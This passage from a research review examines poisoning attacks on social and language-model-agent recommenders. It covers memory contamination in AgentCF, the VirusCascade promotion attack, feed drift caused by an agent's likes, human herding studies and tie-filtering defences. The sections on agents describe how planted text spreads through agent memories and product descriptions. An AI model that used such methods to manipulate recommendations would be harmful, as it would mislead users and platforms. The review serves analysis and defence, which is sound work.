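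This difficulty does not arise in the simulation, where every attempted tie succeeds. Each fake user has up to 30 items, and the published algorithm adds two friends per item, so each fake user can have up to 60 ties. On LastFM, 38 fake users could therefore have about 2,300 ties to the 1,892 real users. If real users accepted 19.3 per cent of requests, the rate among random Facebook users, the attacker would need to send about 12,000 requests, or more than 300 from each account.

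### Coordinating ties and items

MultiAttack uses three agents, which are small learning programs, not language models. Two of them choose friends for a fake user by each picking a different community and then someone in it. The third picks items from the least popular tenth of the catalogue.

All three programs receive the same reward, the share of obscure items on the spies' lists. Another network, the critic, predicts that reward. If it predicts three obscure items in a list of ten and the spies receive four, each program becomes more likely to repeat its recent choices. The shared reward coordinates the programs, because a choice of friends earns a high reward only if it works well with the items chosen at the same time. A version in which one program chose both friends performed about as well, and slightly better on Epinions.

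### Damage to a fixed model

In the main test, the attacker added fake users after GraphSAGE had finished training. The number of fake users was 2 per cent of the number of real users on LastFM and Ciao, and 0.5 per cent on Epinions. The table shows NDCG@10, so a lower score means a more damaging attack.

| Fake users | LastFM | Ciao | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.124 | 0.195 |
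| Random ties, random items | 0.147 | 0.122 | 0.168 |
| Random ties, obscure items | 0.152 | 0.123 | 0.170 |
| Chosen ties, random items | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.181 |
| MultiAttack | 0.118 | 0.106 | 0.154 |

On LastFM, the average number of relevant musicians in a top-ten list fell from 1.37 to 1.05, so users lost about one good recommendation for every three lists.

Chosen ties seem to explain most of MultiAttack's damage on LastFM and Ciao. Even with random items, they produced about four-fifths of the damage on LastFM and three-fifths on Ciao. On Epinions, however, random fake users alone did two-thirds of the damage, and replacing their random ties with chosen ones halved the effect. Wang, Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that ties and items need to be coordinated. That may be right, but the scores have no margins of error, and the test doesn't show why chosen ties did less harm than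 random ones on Epinions.

Every type of fake user in the table has some ties, so the results can't show how much damage the same accounts would do without any.

### Less damage after retraining

In the fixed-model test, the model never learns from the false data, so the test is not strictly a poisoning attack. The researchers also retrained models after adding the fake users. For SocialLGN, which passes embeddings along both social ties and ratings, NDCG@10 fell from 0.253 to 0.244 on LastFM and from 0.0327 to 0.0297 on Ciao. For SBPR, an older social recommender without a graph neural network, it fell from 0.200 to 0.194 on LastFM.

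Retraining can undo some of the harm from false ties. Suppose a model represents Ruth's taste as a single number, calculated by averaging her own starting number with the mean of her friends' numbers. Ruth and her four real friends all start at 4, so the result is 4. Adding a fake friend whose number is 1 lowers the friends' mean to 3.4 and Ruth's result to 3.7. The result stays there if the model is fixed, but retraining can raise Ruth's starting number to 4.6, which brings the result back to 4.

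The model makes this correction only if Ruth's own records show that 3.7 is wrong. Retraining should therefore protect people with long histories better than new users. Retraining also exposes the model to the fake users' invented records, which could make an attack worse, but any such effect was small in these tests.

This probably explains part of the gap, but the two tests also used different models. Without an attack, SocialLGN scored much higher than GraphSAGE on LastFM but only about a quarter as high on Ciao, so the models or the test procedures must differ in other important ways. The gap also looks smaller in relative terms on Ciao, where the score fell by 14 per cent on the fixed model and 9 per cent on the retrained one, compared with 24 and 4 per cent on LastFM. Attacking the same model before and after retraining would show how much retraining itself helps.

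A live service would probably face both situations, since a model that computes embeddings for new accounts between training runs is exposed to the larger effect until it next retrains. After retraining, the harm from an attack may be hard to tell from the harm of a poor design. SocialLGN, for example, was less accurate than LightGCN even without an attack.

MultiAttack also did more damage than other attacks on LastFM when the model was trained on deliberately disturbed data (adversarial training). An anomaly detector caught 6 per cent of its fake users, compared with 22 and 24 per cent for two other attacks.

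### Recommenders with written memories

*AgentCF* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) represents every user and item by a language-model agent with a written memory instead of an embedding. Ruth's memory might be "likes tense crime stories", and the heist thriller's might be "suits people who enjoy clever plots".

To learn about Ruth, the system gives the language model her memory and the memories of two films, one she watched and one she didn't. The model predicts which she would choose. If it is wrong, it rewrites Ruth's memory and the memory of the film she watched, without changing its parameters.

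The film's memory now contains information about Ruth's taste. When the system later evaluates the film for Omar, the language model uses that memory and may add part of it to Omar's memory. Information can therefore pass from Ruth to Omar through a film they share, even if they are not friends.

AgentCF cannot yet replace ordinary recommenders. When ranking ten CDs for each of 100 users, its best version had an NDCG@10 of 0.54. Matrix factorization scored 0.48 with the same small dataset but 0.71 with the full data, which covered over 93,000 users. Zhang and colleagues used small samples because calls to the language model were expensive. The approach has since spread, and *When Memory Takes Gradients* (2026) reports that recent recommender agents almost always store their memories as text.

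### More links and more contamination

Links that carry useful information can also carry an attacker's text. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, tested six attacks on AgentCF with 100 users from the film-rating dataset MovieLens. They varied the number of links by letting each user agent consider one, two or three films per turn, and by shrinking the catalogue from 200 films to 50 so that each film linked more users.

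In the main tests, the attacker controlled a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the film agents. In attacks that spread planted content, the share of other agents with that content in their memories rose quickly and then levelled off.

Considering two films per turn instead of one usually made contamination worse, but a third film often added little. A smaller catalogue increased contamination among films in several attacks but had no consistent effect on users. In a separate test, an attacker tried to extract invented personal details from users' memories. More films per turn made the details leak faster, but the final level of leakage was about the same with two films as with three, and catalogue size made almost no difference.

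More links don't always help the attacker, because they also bring more contact with clean memories. The researchers wrote a simple formula for the odds that a user agent is contaminated:

$$R_U=\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^k}{(1-\alpha)\,k\,\gamma+r}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of films the attacker controls, and $k$ is the number of films per turn. The numerator is the chance of encountering at least one of the attacker's films. The denominator is the recovery rate, where $\gamma$ measures recovery through contact with clean films and $r$ measures recovery that happens regardless of contact. The table shows two extreme cases when the attacker controls a quarter of the films.

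| Films per turn | Chance of meeting an attacker's film | Odds if recovery doesn't depend on contact | Odds if recovery depends only on contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 44% | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 58% | 2.31 | 0.77 |

The odds are relative to those with one film per turn. With more links, the odds more than double in one case and fall by nearly a quarter in the other. Real systems probably fall in between, which may be why the effect on users was so inconsistent. Hu, Xie and colleagues consider the formula too simple, partly because it ignores contamination passed on by the attacker's victims. Its predictions matched some attacks better than others.

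How far planted text spread also depended on where it entered the system. False claims in film descriptions reached users and then other films, whereas claims in user memories reached films but spread less easily to other users. A seller who can edit a product's description may therefore be able to spread false claims further than someone with only a fake user account. Misspellings and similar tampering tended to disappear when the language model rewrote a memory, but planted ideas survived. Systems built on newer language models were harder to contaminate.

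The researchers also tested four defences, each against one attack. The first detects suspicious agents and blocks them from influencing others. It always reduced contamination among users, but barely protected films when links were sparse. The second learns normal behaviour, and gave films little protection except in the smallest catalogue. The third traces how contamination spreads and restricts suspect agents. It worked at every number of films per turn, and best with three. The fourth monitors important agents more closely and adds warnings to their instructions. Its benefit also varied with the number of links.

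These results describe a small system under heavy attack. The attacker controls a quarter of all users and films, far more than MultiAttack's 2 per cent of users. The researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant across repeated runs, or whether the defences made recommendations worse.

### A claim that stays after its source has gone

A much smaller intrusion can also spread. In *Virus Cascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added one artificial user to an AgentCF system with the records of 100 real users from Amazon's CD section. They put four unusual phrases about music in the artificial user's memory, let that user take part in one round, and then removed it.

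After that round, 2 per cent of the other users had at least one of the phrases in their memories. Four rounds later, 38 per cent had had one at some point, although no further false information had entered the system. In a parallel run without the artificial user, the phrases appeared in about 2 per cent of memories. Of the memories that had contained a phrase, 78 to 82 per cent still contained at least one in each later round.

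The researchers also checked whether users' final memories expressed the planted claim, and grouped the users by distance from the artificial user. Users one step away shared an item with the artificial user, and those two steps away shared an item with a user one step away.

| Distance from the artificial user | Number of users | Final memories with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 12 | 33.6% |
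| Two steps | 25 | 25.8% |
| Further away | 63 | 6.7% |

An artificial user with the same history but without the claim produced no such memories, so the claim itself spread through the links, and similar purchases alone can't explain the pattern. However, the figures in the table average only about 15 per cent across all users, well below the 38 per cent who had picked up a phrase, apparently because some memories contained a phrase but not the claim.

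Hao and colleagues then built an attack, VirusCascade, to promote a product that few people had bought. The attacker rewrites the product's description and controls one fake user for every 20 real ones. The fake users interact with popular items before the promoted one, but they have no friends and write no reviews. The product reached the top 20 for an average of 38.4 per cent of real users across three versions of the recommender and two datasets, CDs and films, compared with an average of 19.9 per cent for the best rival attack in each setting.

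The product was always among the 100 candidates that the system ranked, so a random order would put it in the top 20 for 20 per cent of users. On a real service, an obscure product might never become a candidate. The researchers do not report how often the product reached the top 20 without an attack, so the size of the increase is unknown. The accuracy of other recommendations changed little, which would make this attack harder to notice than one that makes all recommendations worse.

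The description and the fake users worked much better together than separately. On CDs with the basic AgentCF system, the product reached the top 20 for 37 per cent of users under the full attack, 13 per cent when the fake users' purchases were random, and 7 per cent when it kept its original description.

The cascade was important for promoting CDs but apparently much less so for films. The attack was also tested on systems where users had changing memories but items had fixed descriptions, so items could no longer pass on what earlier buyers liked. Average exposure fell from 46 to 21 per cent for CDs, but only from 31 to 29 per cent for films.

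The effect also weakened in larger systems. With five fake users among 500 real ones instead of 100, the product reached the top 20 for an average of 12 per cent of users. The effect faded over 20 rounds but remained measurable. The most effective of four defences, which worked on the memories, cut average exposure on CDs to 14 per cent, but it also changed how the recommender operated.

### Likes that change a feed

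False information can also build up in one person's feed without passing between users. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied language-model agents that browse social media and like posts on a person's behalf. The simulated platform scores a post by multiplying two quantities:

$$\text{score}=\text{similarity to the user's profile}\times(1+\text{average similarity to recently liked posts}).$$

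The attacker plants a series of posts that closely match the user's profile at first and gradually move away from it. Each like makes the next, less relevant posts more likely to appear.

Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to Ruth's profile and a planted post has 0.68. With no likes, the ordinary post ranks higher. Now suppose Ruth's agent has liked several earlier planted posts, whose average similarity is 0.95 to the new planted post and 0.58 to the ordinary one. The planted post now ranks higher, with a score of $0.68\times1.95\approx1.33$ to the ordinary post's $0.80\times1.58\approx1.26$.

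The feed can move only so far. Under the simplifying assumptions in the researchers' proof, if the last ordinary post to make the candidate pool has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile, planted posts need a similarity of at least 0.59 to get in. Posts with almost no connection to the user's interests therefore could not get in this way.

In simulations with 50 user profiles and six language models, the least relevant group of planted posts took an average of about 180 to 250 rounds to fill half the feed, depending on the model. Of the 200 planted posts, 48 to 68 became candidates only because the likes had raised their similarity to the profile, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of these. Planted posts also took up a large share of the feed in a test with OpenClaw, an agent that people can use to manage their accounts.

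The simulation's conditions favoured the attacker. It had only 2,000 ordinary posts, and the platform stopped showing posts the agent had already liked, so some of the best ordinary matches disappeared over time. The simulation also left out other users' activity, so although it shows that one agent's likes can reinforce a false signal, it doesn't show that the signal would spread to other users' feeds.

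### How these links compare with human ties

Influence between agents resembles human influence in some respects. In VirusCascade's tests, it weakened with distance. When Zhang and colleagues gave user agents reviews written by other agents, positive reviews made them more likely to buy and negative ones less likely, and reviews from users with similar tastes influenced them more.

Language models can also conform to a group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measures how often models abandon a correct answer when all their peers give the same wrong one, and compares the results with the 32 per cent rate in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments on people. The models' conformity depended on the group's standing. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that expecting further contact could increase conformity, as it does in people, but the effect varied greatly between models.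 These experiments tested answers to questions, so they don't show that the same pressures operate when a recommender rewrites a memory.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gives evidence from a setting closer to ordinary social media. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted their communities' norms, but showed little emotional reciprocity and seldom engaged in real dialogue. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found fewer mutual connections and much more unequal attention than in human networks. People wrote the agents' instructions, so these patterns partly reflect human choices.

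Unlike friendships, the links in AgentCF come directly from shared items, so two linked users always have at least one item in common. Friends on Yelp, by contrast, had very few businesses in common. This makes AgentCF's links more relevant to taste but also easier to fake, because a fake account can link itself to Ruth by buying a CD she bought, without needing her to accept a friend request.

SybilRank and similar methods depend on users' consent to limit fake accounts' ties, but accounts can be linked through a shared item without anyone's consent. In AgentCF, for example, a fake account that buys one popular CD gains a link to everyone else who has bought it.

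## From a manipulated recommendation to a changed choice

Attack studies measure whether a target item reaches a user's recommendation list, or how much worse the lists become, but they don't observe real people choosing from those lists. Other researchers have studied people's choices by planting false signs of popularity, such as an upvote or a download count, and tracking what people did next. The false signals changed what many people tried, but the available evidence suggests that they had much less effect on what people liked.

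### One false vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, experimented on an unnamed news site where users vote each other's comments up or down. According to MIT News, the site resembled Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers gave some new comments a false upvote and others a false downvote, and left the rest alone.

A single false upvote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25 per cent on average. A false downvote had no lasting effect on the score. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed the downvote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

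Turnout helps explain the asymmetry. False upvotes and false downvotes both prompted more people to vote, and people on the site were more inclined to vote up than down. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this could work.

| False vote | Later upvotes | Later downvotes | Score from later votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| Up | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Down | 8 | 4 | +4 |

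In the last row, the false downvote lowers the share of upvotes from 70 to 67 per cent. But two extra people vote, so the score ends up where it would have been without the false vote. After a false upvote, higher turnout and more favourable opinion both raise the score.

The herding also varied with whether the comment's author was the reader's friend or enemy. But the false vote didn't carry a friend's name, so the experiment can't show whether a friend's vote sways people more than a stranger's.

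Whether false downvotes get corrected may depend on how a site ranks its content. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments and checked the scores four days later. A false upvote raised a post's final score by 11 per cent on average, but comments did not gain similarly. False downvotes lowered the final scores of posts by 5 per cent and of comments by 37 per cent. A few very high scores dominate these averages, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but differences also appeared in statistical tests that don't rely on averages.

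Reddit ranks comments by score, whereas Glenski and Weninger describe the earlier site as ranking them only by time. A downvoted Reddit comment can therefore drop out of view before anyone corrects its score. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, users of a recommender will find it harder to undo a demotion than a promotion. Ruth can watch the horror film and decide that it is terrible, but she can't defend a good film that the service no longer shows her.

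### A chart turned upside down

The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested a much larger distortion than one vote, using a music website they had earlier built with Peter Dodds to study genuine popularity. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), the three let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

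Popular songs were more dominant in the worlds where people saw download counts, and the same song could succeed in one world and fail in another. The best songs, judged by their downloads among people who saw no counts, rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but the rest could have almost any outcome.

The order of the songs also mattered. The first experiment arranged them at random in a grid, and the second listed them from most to least downloaded. Salganik and Watts (2009) report that the change to a ranked list raised the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, from about 0.34 to about 0.50. A recommender also puts the items it scores highest first, so its ranking could amplify a cue in the same way.

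In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the true popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false ranking became self-fulfilling over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The false ranking also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Some people ignore the chart and choose what they think is best. Their choices improve the better song's position, which gives later visitors a reason to choose it too. This works only if people keep coming across the better song. The music site listed only 48 songs, so a determined visitor could find a good one at the bottom. A film service with 10,000 titles might never show Ruth the better film.

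The fall in downloads makes sense if people rely on others' choices to decide what to hear but judge the music for themselves. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed data from the music site and found that other people's choices affected which songs participants sampled, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A false chart therefore leads people to worse songs, and they download a smaller share of what they hear.

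The counts on this site were anonymous, so participants had no friend to please or keep up with. Seeing a friend's name could add that motive, as the WeChat results for status goods suggest, and the influence might then last beyond the first listen.

### Trying an artist and liking the music

Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, tested cues from friends in two stages. They showed 237 people unfamiliar musicians, each with a line of text such as a friend's name or the number of friends who liked the musician on Facebook. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check out each one. About five days later, on average, 175 of them came back, listened to songs by some of these musicians and rated the music, this time without seeing the line of text.

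| Text shown with the musician | Likelihood of trying | Rating after listening |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a random friend who liked the musician | 2.08 | 4.57 |
| Number of friends | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| Number of Facebook users | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| Name of a close friend | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| Name of a close friend and number of friends | 2.71 | 4.63 |

The type of text slightly affected people's willingness to try a musician but did not significantly affect how much they liked the music. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.17, so people's stated willingness accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in their later ratings of the music ($0.17^2 \approx 0.03$).

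Even the effect on interest is uncertain. When the text had to name a close friend, Sharma and Cosley showed only musicians that a close friend had liked, so the musicians in the last two rows may have suited participants better regardless of the text. Everyone also saw some kind of text, so the study cannot show how much a friend's name adds compared with no text.

Participants' comments suggest that showing a fake account's name could make a recommendation less persuasive. A trusted friend's name made a recommendation more credible, but the name of a friend with unknown or incompatible tastes could put people off. One participant ruled out musicians solely because of who liked them. The stranger's name might similarly make Ruth less interested in the horror film, even though the tie had put it at the top of her list. An attacker might do better on a service that uses ties to rank items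 but doesn't display names.

A seller who earns money from every viewing doesn't need Ruth to enjoy the film. But her enjoyment may determine whether the service recommends the film to anyone else.

### A loop that fades or grows

The false tie moves the horror film up Ruth's list, and the service shows the stranger's name beside it. Ruth watches the film. The service then shows her friends that she watched it and adds the viewing to the data for its next round of training. Some of her friends watch the film too, and the service uses their viewings in the same way.

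Whether this loop fades or grows depends on how many further viewings each viewing causes. Suppose a viewing brings the film to the attention of $F$ friends, and a share $p$ of them watch it as a result. After retraining, it also puts the film on the lists of $L$ other people, of whom a share $q$ watch it. The number of further viewings is then

$$R = Fp + Lq.$$

The first round is the 100 initial viewings. If $R$ is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total number of viewings is $100/(1-R)$. If $R$ is above 1, each round is larger than the last. The table assumes that $p$ is 2 per cent, which is within the range that the WeChat experiment allows for the effect of a friend's like, and that $q$ is 1 per cent.

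| Assumption | $R$ | Viewings after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each viewing reaches 10 friends and 10 others | 0.3 | 143 | 143 |
| Each viewing reaches 40 friends and 40 others | 1.2 | 744 | 2,596 |
| As above, but only if the viewer likes the film, and 40% do | 0.48 | 187 | 192 |

In the second row, the service treats every viewing as a recommendation. In the third, it shows the film to others only after a good rating, and the loop fades. The choice of training data can therefore matter as much as the strength of the cue. If false cues mainly persuade people to try things, a service that learns from clicks will be easier to mislead than one that learns from ratings.

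Growth can't continue for ever, because most people watch a film only once and the film eventually runs out of people who might be interested. Friends' names alone wouldn't easily sustain growth either. If 2 per cent of the friends reached went on to watch the film, each viewing would have to reach more than 50 friends.

### An account that keeps pushing

The stranger could also promote horror films in general, by watching one after another. Bressan, Leucci and colleagues (2016), in *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties*, analyse a model of repeated choices that fits this case. Each person sometimes follows their own taste and sometimes copies something that a friend has chosen. In the long run, the share of person $u$'s choices that go to a given product satisfies

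$$x_u = (1-\alpha_u)\,b_u + \alpha_u\sum_v w_{vu}\,x_v.$$

Here $b_u$ is the share that $u$ would choose independently, $\alpha_u$ is how often $u$ copies, and $w_{vu}$ is the probability of copying friend $v$. Bressan and colleagues prove that average behaviour settles at this point as long as old choices gradually lose their influence.

Suppose Ruth and her four friends all know each other, and that horror would make up 20 per cent of each person's viewing if they followed only their own tastes. Only Ruth has befriended the stranger, who watches nothing but horror and copies nobody. Everyone else copies each of their friends equally often. Solving the equations gives these shares.

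| How often people copy a friend | Horror in Ruth's viewing | Horror in her friends' viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 20% |
| Half the time | 29% | 22% |
| Nine times in ten | 49% | 40% |

When people copy half the time, the stranger has a noticeable effect on Ruth but hardly any on her friends. When they copy nine times in ten, the stranger's influence doubles the share of horror in what the friends watch. People's own tastes limit this effect. If the five never followed their own tastes, they would end up watching only horror, because the stranger would be the only one whose choices didn't depend on anybody else's.

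In experiments with the structures of real social networks, Bressan and colleagues found that the networks prevented large market distortions, even though some users were highly influential. But they chose how often users copied instead of measuring it. Their model also keeps the weight of each tie fixed, whereas a real service might give the stranger more weight each time Ruth followed the stranger's lead.

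People may also resist a recommendation that is too far from their views. In *On personal recommendations in social networks*, Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026) model opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, and a recommendation has less effect the further it is from a person's opinion. With the sensitivity they use in one example, a group that starts at 0 will end up at 0.7 if it keeps receiving a recommendation of 0.7, but at only about 0.05 if the recommendation is 0.9. The researchers have not tested this against human behaviour. If people do react this way, the stranger would do better to start with a dark thriller than with the goriest film in the catalogue.

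### Measured and assumed links

Researchers have measured several links in this chain separately. Some people accept fake friends, false ties can change a simulated recommender's lists, and friends' names can change what people click on. In the wall-colour experiment on Kaixin001, people responded to invented claims about their friends' choices.

Combining these results gives a very rough estimate of an attack's effect. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 friend requests and users accept 193 of them, matching the acceptance rate among random Facebook users in 2011. In the FilmTrust simulation, when a promoted film was not already on a target's list, the attack put it there in at most about 22 per cent of cases. At that rate, the film would reach about 42 lists. If a tenth of those users clicked on it, which is well above the click rates on WeChat adverts, the attacker would get about four clicks.

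This estimate combines figures from three services, and people may click on film recommendations more readily than on adverts. In other respects it favours the attacker, because the FilmTrust attacker had full knowledge of the data and a separate account for each target. Four clicks would hardly be worth the effort unless the loop multiplied them.

The evidence is weakest on how the effect of a few choices prompted by a friend's name multiplies through other people's recommendations. Such choices can become training data on Facebook, but no published experiment seems to have measured how they change what other people are recommended. No study appears to have followed a false tie from an accepted request to a changed ranking, a real choice and a retrained model.

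An outsider could hardly run that experiment ethically, because it would require deceiving people with fake friends and corrupting a live service's data. A platform could learn most of what the experiment would show without deceiving anyone. It could randomly leave some genuine ties out of the ranking, hide some friends' names, or do both, then track what the users and their friends choose after the next training run.

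### Manipulation on real platforms

The closest real-world case is the Instagram pod, a group of real people who fake enthusiasm by agreeing to like and comment on each other's posts. *Influencer Cartels* (Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar, 2024) studied nine pods, whose members had submitted 220,893 posts. Before submitting a post, a member typically had to like and comment on the last five posts submitted by others, and software enforced this rule.

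Pods exploit both popularity and social ties. Instagram shows posts with more engagement to more people, and it is more likely to show people a post that someone they follow has liked or commented on. A pod member's insincere like can therefore put a post in front of that member's genuine followers, so the attacker doesn't need to create false ties.

Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar found that members' posts received more likes and comments after they joined a pod, and that members were more likely to have disclosed sponsored posts. They do not claim that the pods caused all of this. People who join may also be working harder on their accounts in other ways, and some of the extra comments come directly from the pod. In *The Pod People*, Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020) estimate that using pods led to significantly more comments on a user's later posts from people who were probably not taking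 part in the scheme. Their estimate does not separate the effect of Instagram's ranking from the effect of seeing other people's comments.

The extra attention is often of little use to advertisers. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar compared the interests of people who wrote posts with those of people who commented. In pods open to any topic, they estimate that an advertiser who paid the normal price for a comment would get only 3 to 18 per cent of its normal value. In pods limited to one topic, such as fitness, the estimate was 60 to 85 per cent. A recommender that treated these comments as evidence of shared taste would also overestimate how similar the users' interests are.

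Instagram considers pods a violation of its rules. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Removes 10 Instagram Algorithm-Gaming Groups* reports that Instagram confirmed the removal of ten groups people had used to organise pods. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the sale and purchase of fake indicators of influence, such as followers and views. However, Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar point out that the rule doesn't directly cover pods, since members trade engagement with each other.

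Programmers share code on GitHub, where users give projects stars and many treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. Some people buy fake stars to make projects look popular. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified projects with suspected fake-star campaigns. About 90 per cent of these projects had already disappeared from the site, and their names suggest that many were malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. Of those still online, 78 had appeared on GitHub's list of trending projects.

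The researchers then tested whether fake stars attracted real ones. The table shows the estimated percentage change in a project's new real stars associated with a 1 per cent increase in each type of star.

| When | After 1% more real stars | After 1% more fake stars |
|---|---|---|
| Next month | +0.36% | +0.07% |
| Month after that | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Later months | +0.10% | −0.04% |

In the first two months, fake stars had about a fifth of the effect of real ones. After that, the projects gained fewer real stars than the model would otherwise predict. The researchers suggest that visitors may have noticed the lack of other activity, such as contributions from real developers. They also warn that the figures don't prove causation, because a developer who is short-sighted enough to buy stars may neglect the project in other ways.

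## Defences that filter ties or limit influence

Ruth's film service can't tell from its tie table which of her five friends is fake. It could still discard ties that seem useless for predicting her taste, or limit how much any account can change her recommendations until that account has proved reliable. Recent research has focused on filtering ties, mostly to improve accuracy, and has tested the filters almost entirely on random false ties. Limiting influence is an older idea with stronger mathematical guarantees, but it also restricts honest newcomers.

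### Keeping the ties that preferences support

Social denoising means removing or down-weighting ties that don't help to predict preferences. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Preference-Guided Denoising for Graph based Social Recommendation*, built a filter called GDMSR that gives each tie a confidence score based on what the two people have chosen. It computes the score by feeding both people's items into a transformer, a neural network that compares every item in its input with every other. GDMSR is trained to score real friends above unconnected pairs and to learn item embeddings that predict what people choose.

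Some of the friendships it learns from are themselves misleading, and no label identifies them. Every few rounds, GDMSR therefore sets aside each user's lowest-scoring ties and trains on the rest. When training ends, it deletes low-scoring ties for good. How heavily it cuts depends on the number of friends $|F_u|$ that user $u$ has:

$$\eta_u=\lfloor\log_{10}|F_u|\rfloor^{\gamma}\times R,$$

where $\gamma$ and $R$ are settings, and users below a minimum number of friends lose no ties at all. The logarithm rounds down to 1 for someone with 10 to 99 friends and to 2 for someone with 100 to 999. For Ruth it rounds down to zero. As long as $\gamma$ is positive, GDMSR would leave all five of her ties in place, however badly the stranger scored. Quan and colleagues had a sensible reason for this, since people with few friends can least afford to lose one. But they are also the people whom a single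 false tie moves most.

Quan and colleagues tested their filter, GDMSR, by adding random ties to data from the review site Ciao until there were as many fake ties as real ones. GDMSR removed 16 per cent of the fake ties and 9 per cent of the real ones. They call this an accuracy of 64 per cent, because 16 of every 25 ties removed were fake. But 84 per cent of the fake ties and 91 per cent of the real ones remained, so the fake share of the network fell only from 50 to 48 per cent.

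GDMSR, a filter for social ties, made two social recommenders more accurate on the original data, by up to 10 per cent compared with the best rival filter. It did badly when Choi and colleagues retested it under their own training rules. On Douban-Book, its NDCG@20 was 0.0724, compared with 0.1058 for LightGCN, which ignores ties.

### An information bottleneck

Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Bottlenecked Social Recommendation*, start from a more principled question: what is the smallest part of the social network that still predicts people's choices? Write $S$ for the original tie table, $S'$ for the filtered one and $R$ for the table of what users have chosen. Their method, GBSR, looks for the $S'$ that maximises

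$$I(R;S')-\beta\,I(S';S).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards a filtered network that helps predict choices, while the second penalises one that retains a lot of the original network. The setting $\beta$ determines how strict the filter is.

Neither term is practical to calculate directly, so GBSR replaces the first with an ordinary training loss that favours ranking items a user chose above items the user didn't. For the second, it computes users' embeddings with the original network and again with the filtered one, then penalises statistical dependence between the two sets. Without this penalty, the filtered recommender was less accurate on all three datasets than the same recommender with no filter. The full method's NDCG@20 was 10 to 17 per cent higher than that of the best competing method.

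GBSR gives each tie a random switch, either 0 (reject) or 1 (accept), and uses the two users' embeddings to learn the probability of acceptance. During training, it uses a smooth version of the switch. The published formula then adds a constant, set to 0.5, to the switch's value. A rejected tie therefore has a weight of 0.5 and an accepted tie has a weight of 1.5, so rejection reduces a tie's weight by two-thirds without removing it.

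Suppose GBSR accepts Ruth's four real friends and correctly rejects the stranger. In a weighted average of her friends, the stranger's share is

$$\frac{0.5}{4\times1.5+0.5}\approx 7.7\%,$$

down from 20 per cent. In the earlier film example, the horror film overtook the thriller once the stranger's share passed about 5.7 per cent, so it would still be first on Ruth's list. A user with forty real friends would be safe, because the stranger's share would be under 1 per cent. GBSR's actual calculation also mixes in the user's own items, which should help, though two ratings can't help much.

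### Preferences that survive changes to the network

A year later, in *Invariance Matters*, Yang and colleagues gave up on identifying every bad tie. Their method, SGIL, makes several altered copies of the social network, each with different ties weakened, and looks for user preferences that predict choices about equally well in all of them. If $L_k$ is the recommendation loss on copy $k$ of $K$, SGIL minimises

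$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_K).$$

With three copies and $\beta$ set to 1, a model with losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 has a total of 0.40. One with losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 has the same average, but the variance raises its total to about 0.45, so training favours the steadier model. If a prediction about Ruth depends entirely on one friend, it will be good in some copies and poor in others, and the variance term penalises that dependence. SGIL also periodically trains the component that alters the network, with the aim of making the losses differ as much as possible, so that the copies don't become too similar.

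Yang and colleagues added random fake ties to the data, up to two for every real one, and every model became less accurate. At the highest level, SGIL scored about 28 per cent better than its backbone, which is LightGCN with friends added to each user's neighbours. Most of that lead may come from SGIL being a better recommender in general, rather than from protection against fake ties, because SGIL was already 17 to 27 per cent better on NDCG@20, depending on the dataset, when no fake ties were added.

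SGIL's gains were larger for users with few records. Training it took one to three times as long as training the backbone. Yang and colleagues found SGIL more accurate than GBSR on all three of their datasets, but Choi and colleagues found GBSR more accurate on all three of theirs, which came from the same sites. The ranking of these filters evidently depends on each group's test setup.

### Why random ties are an easy test

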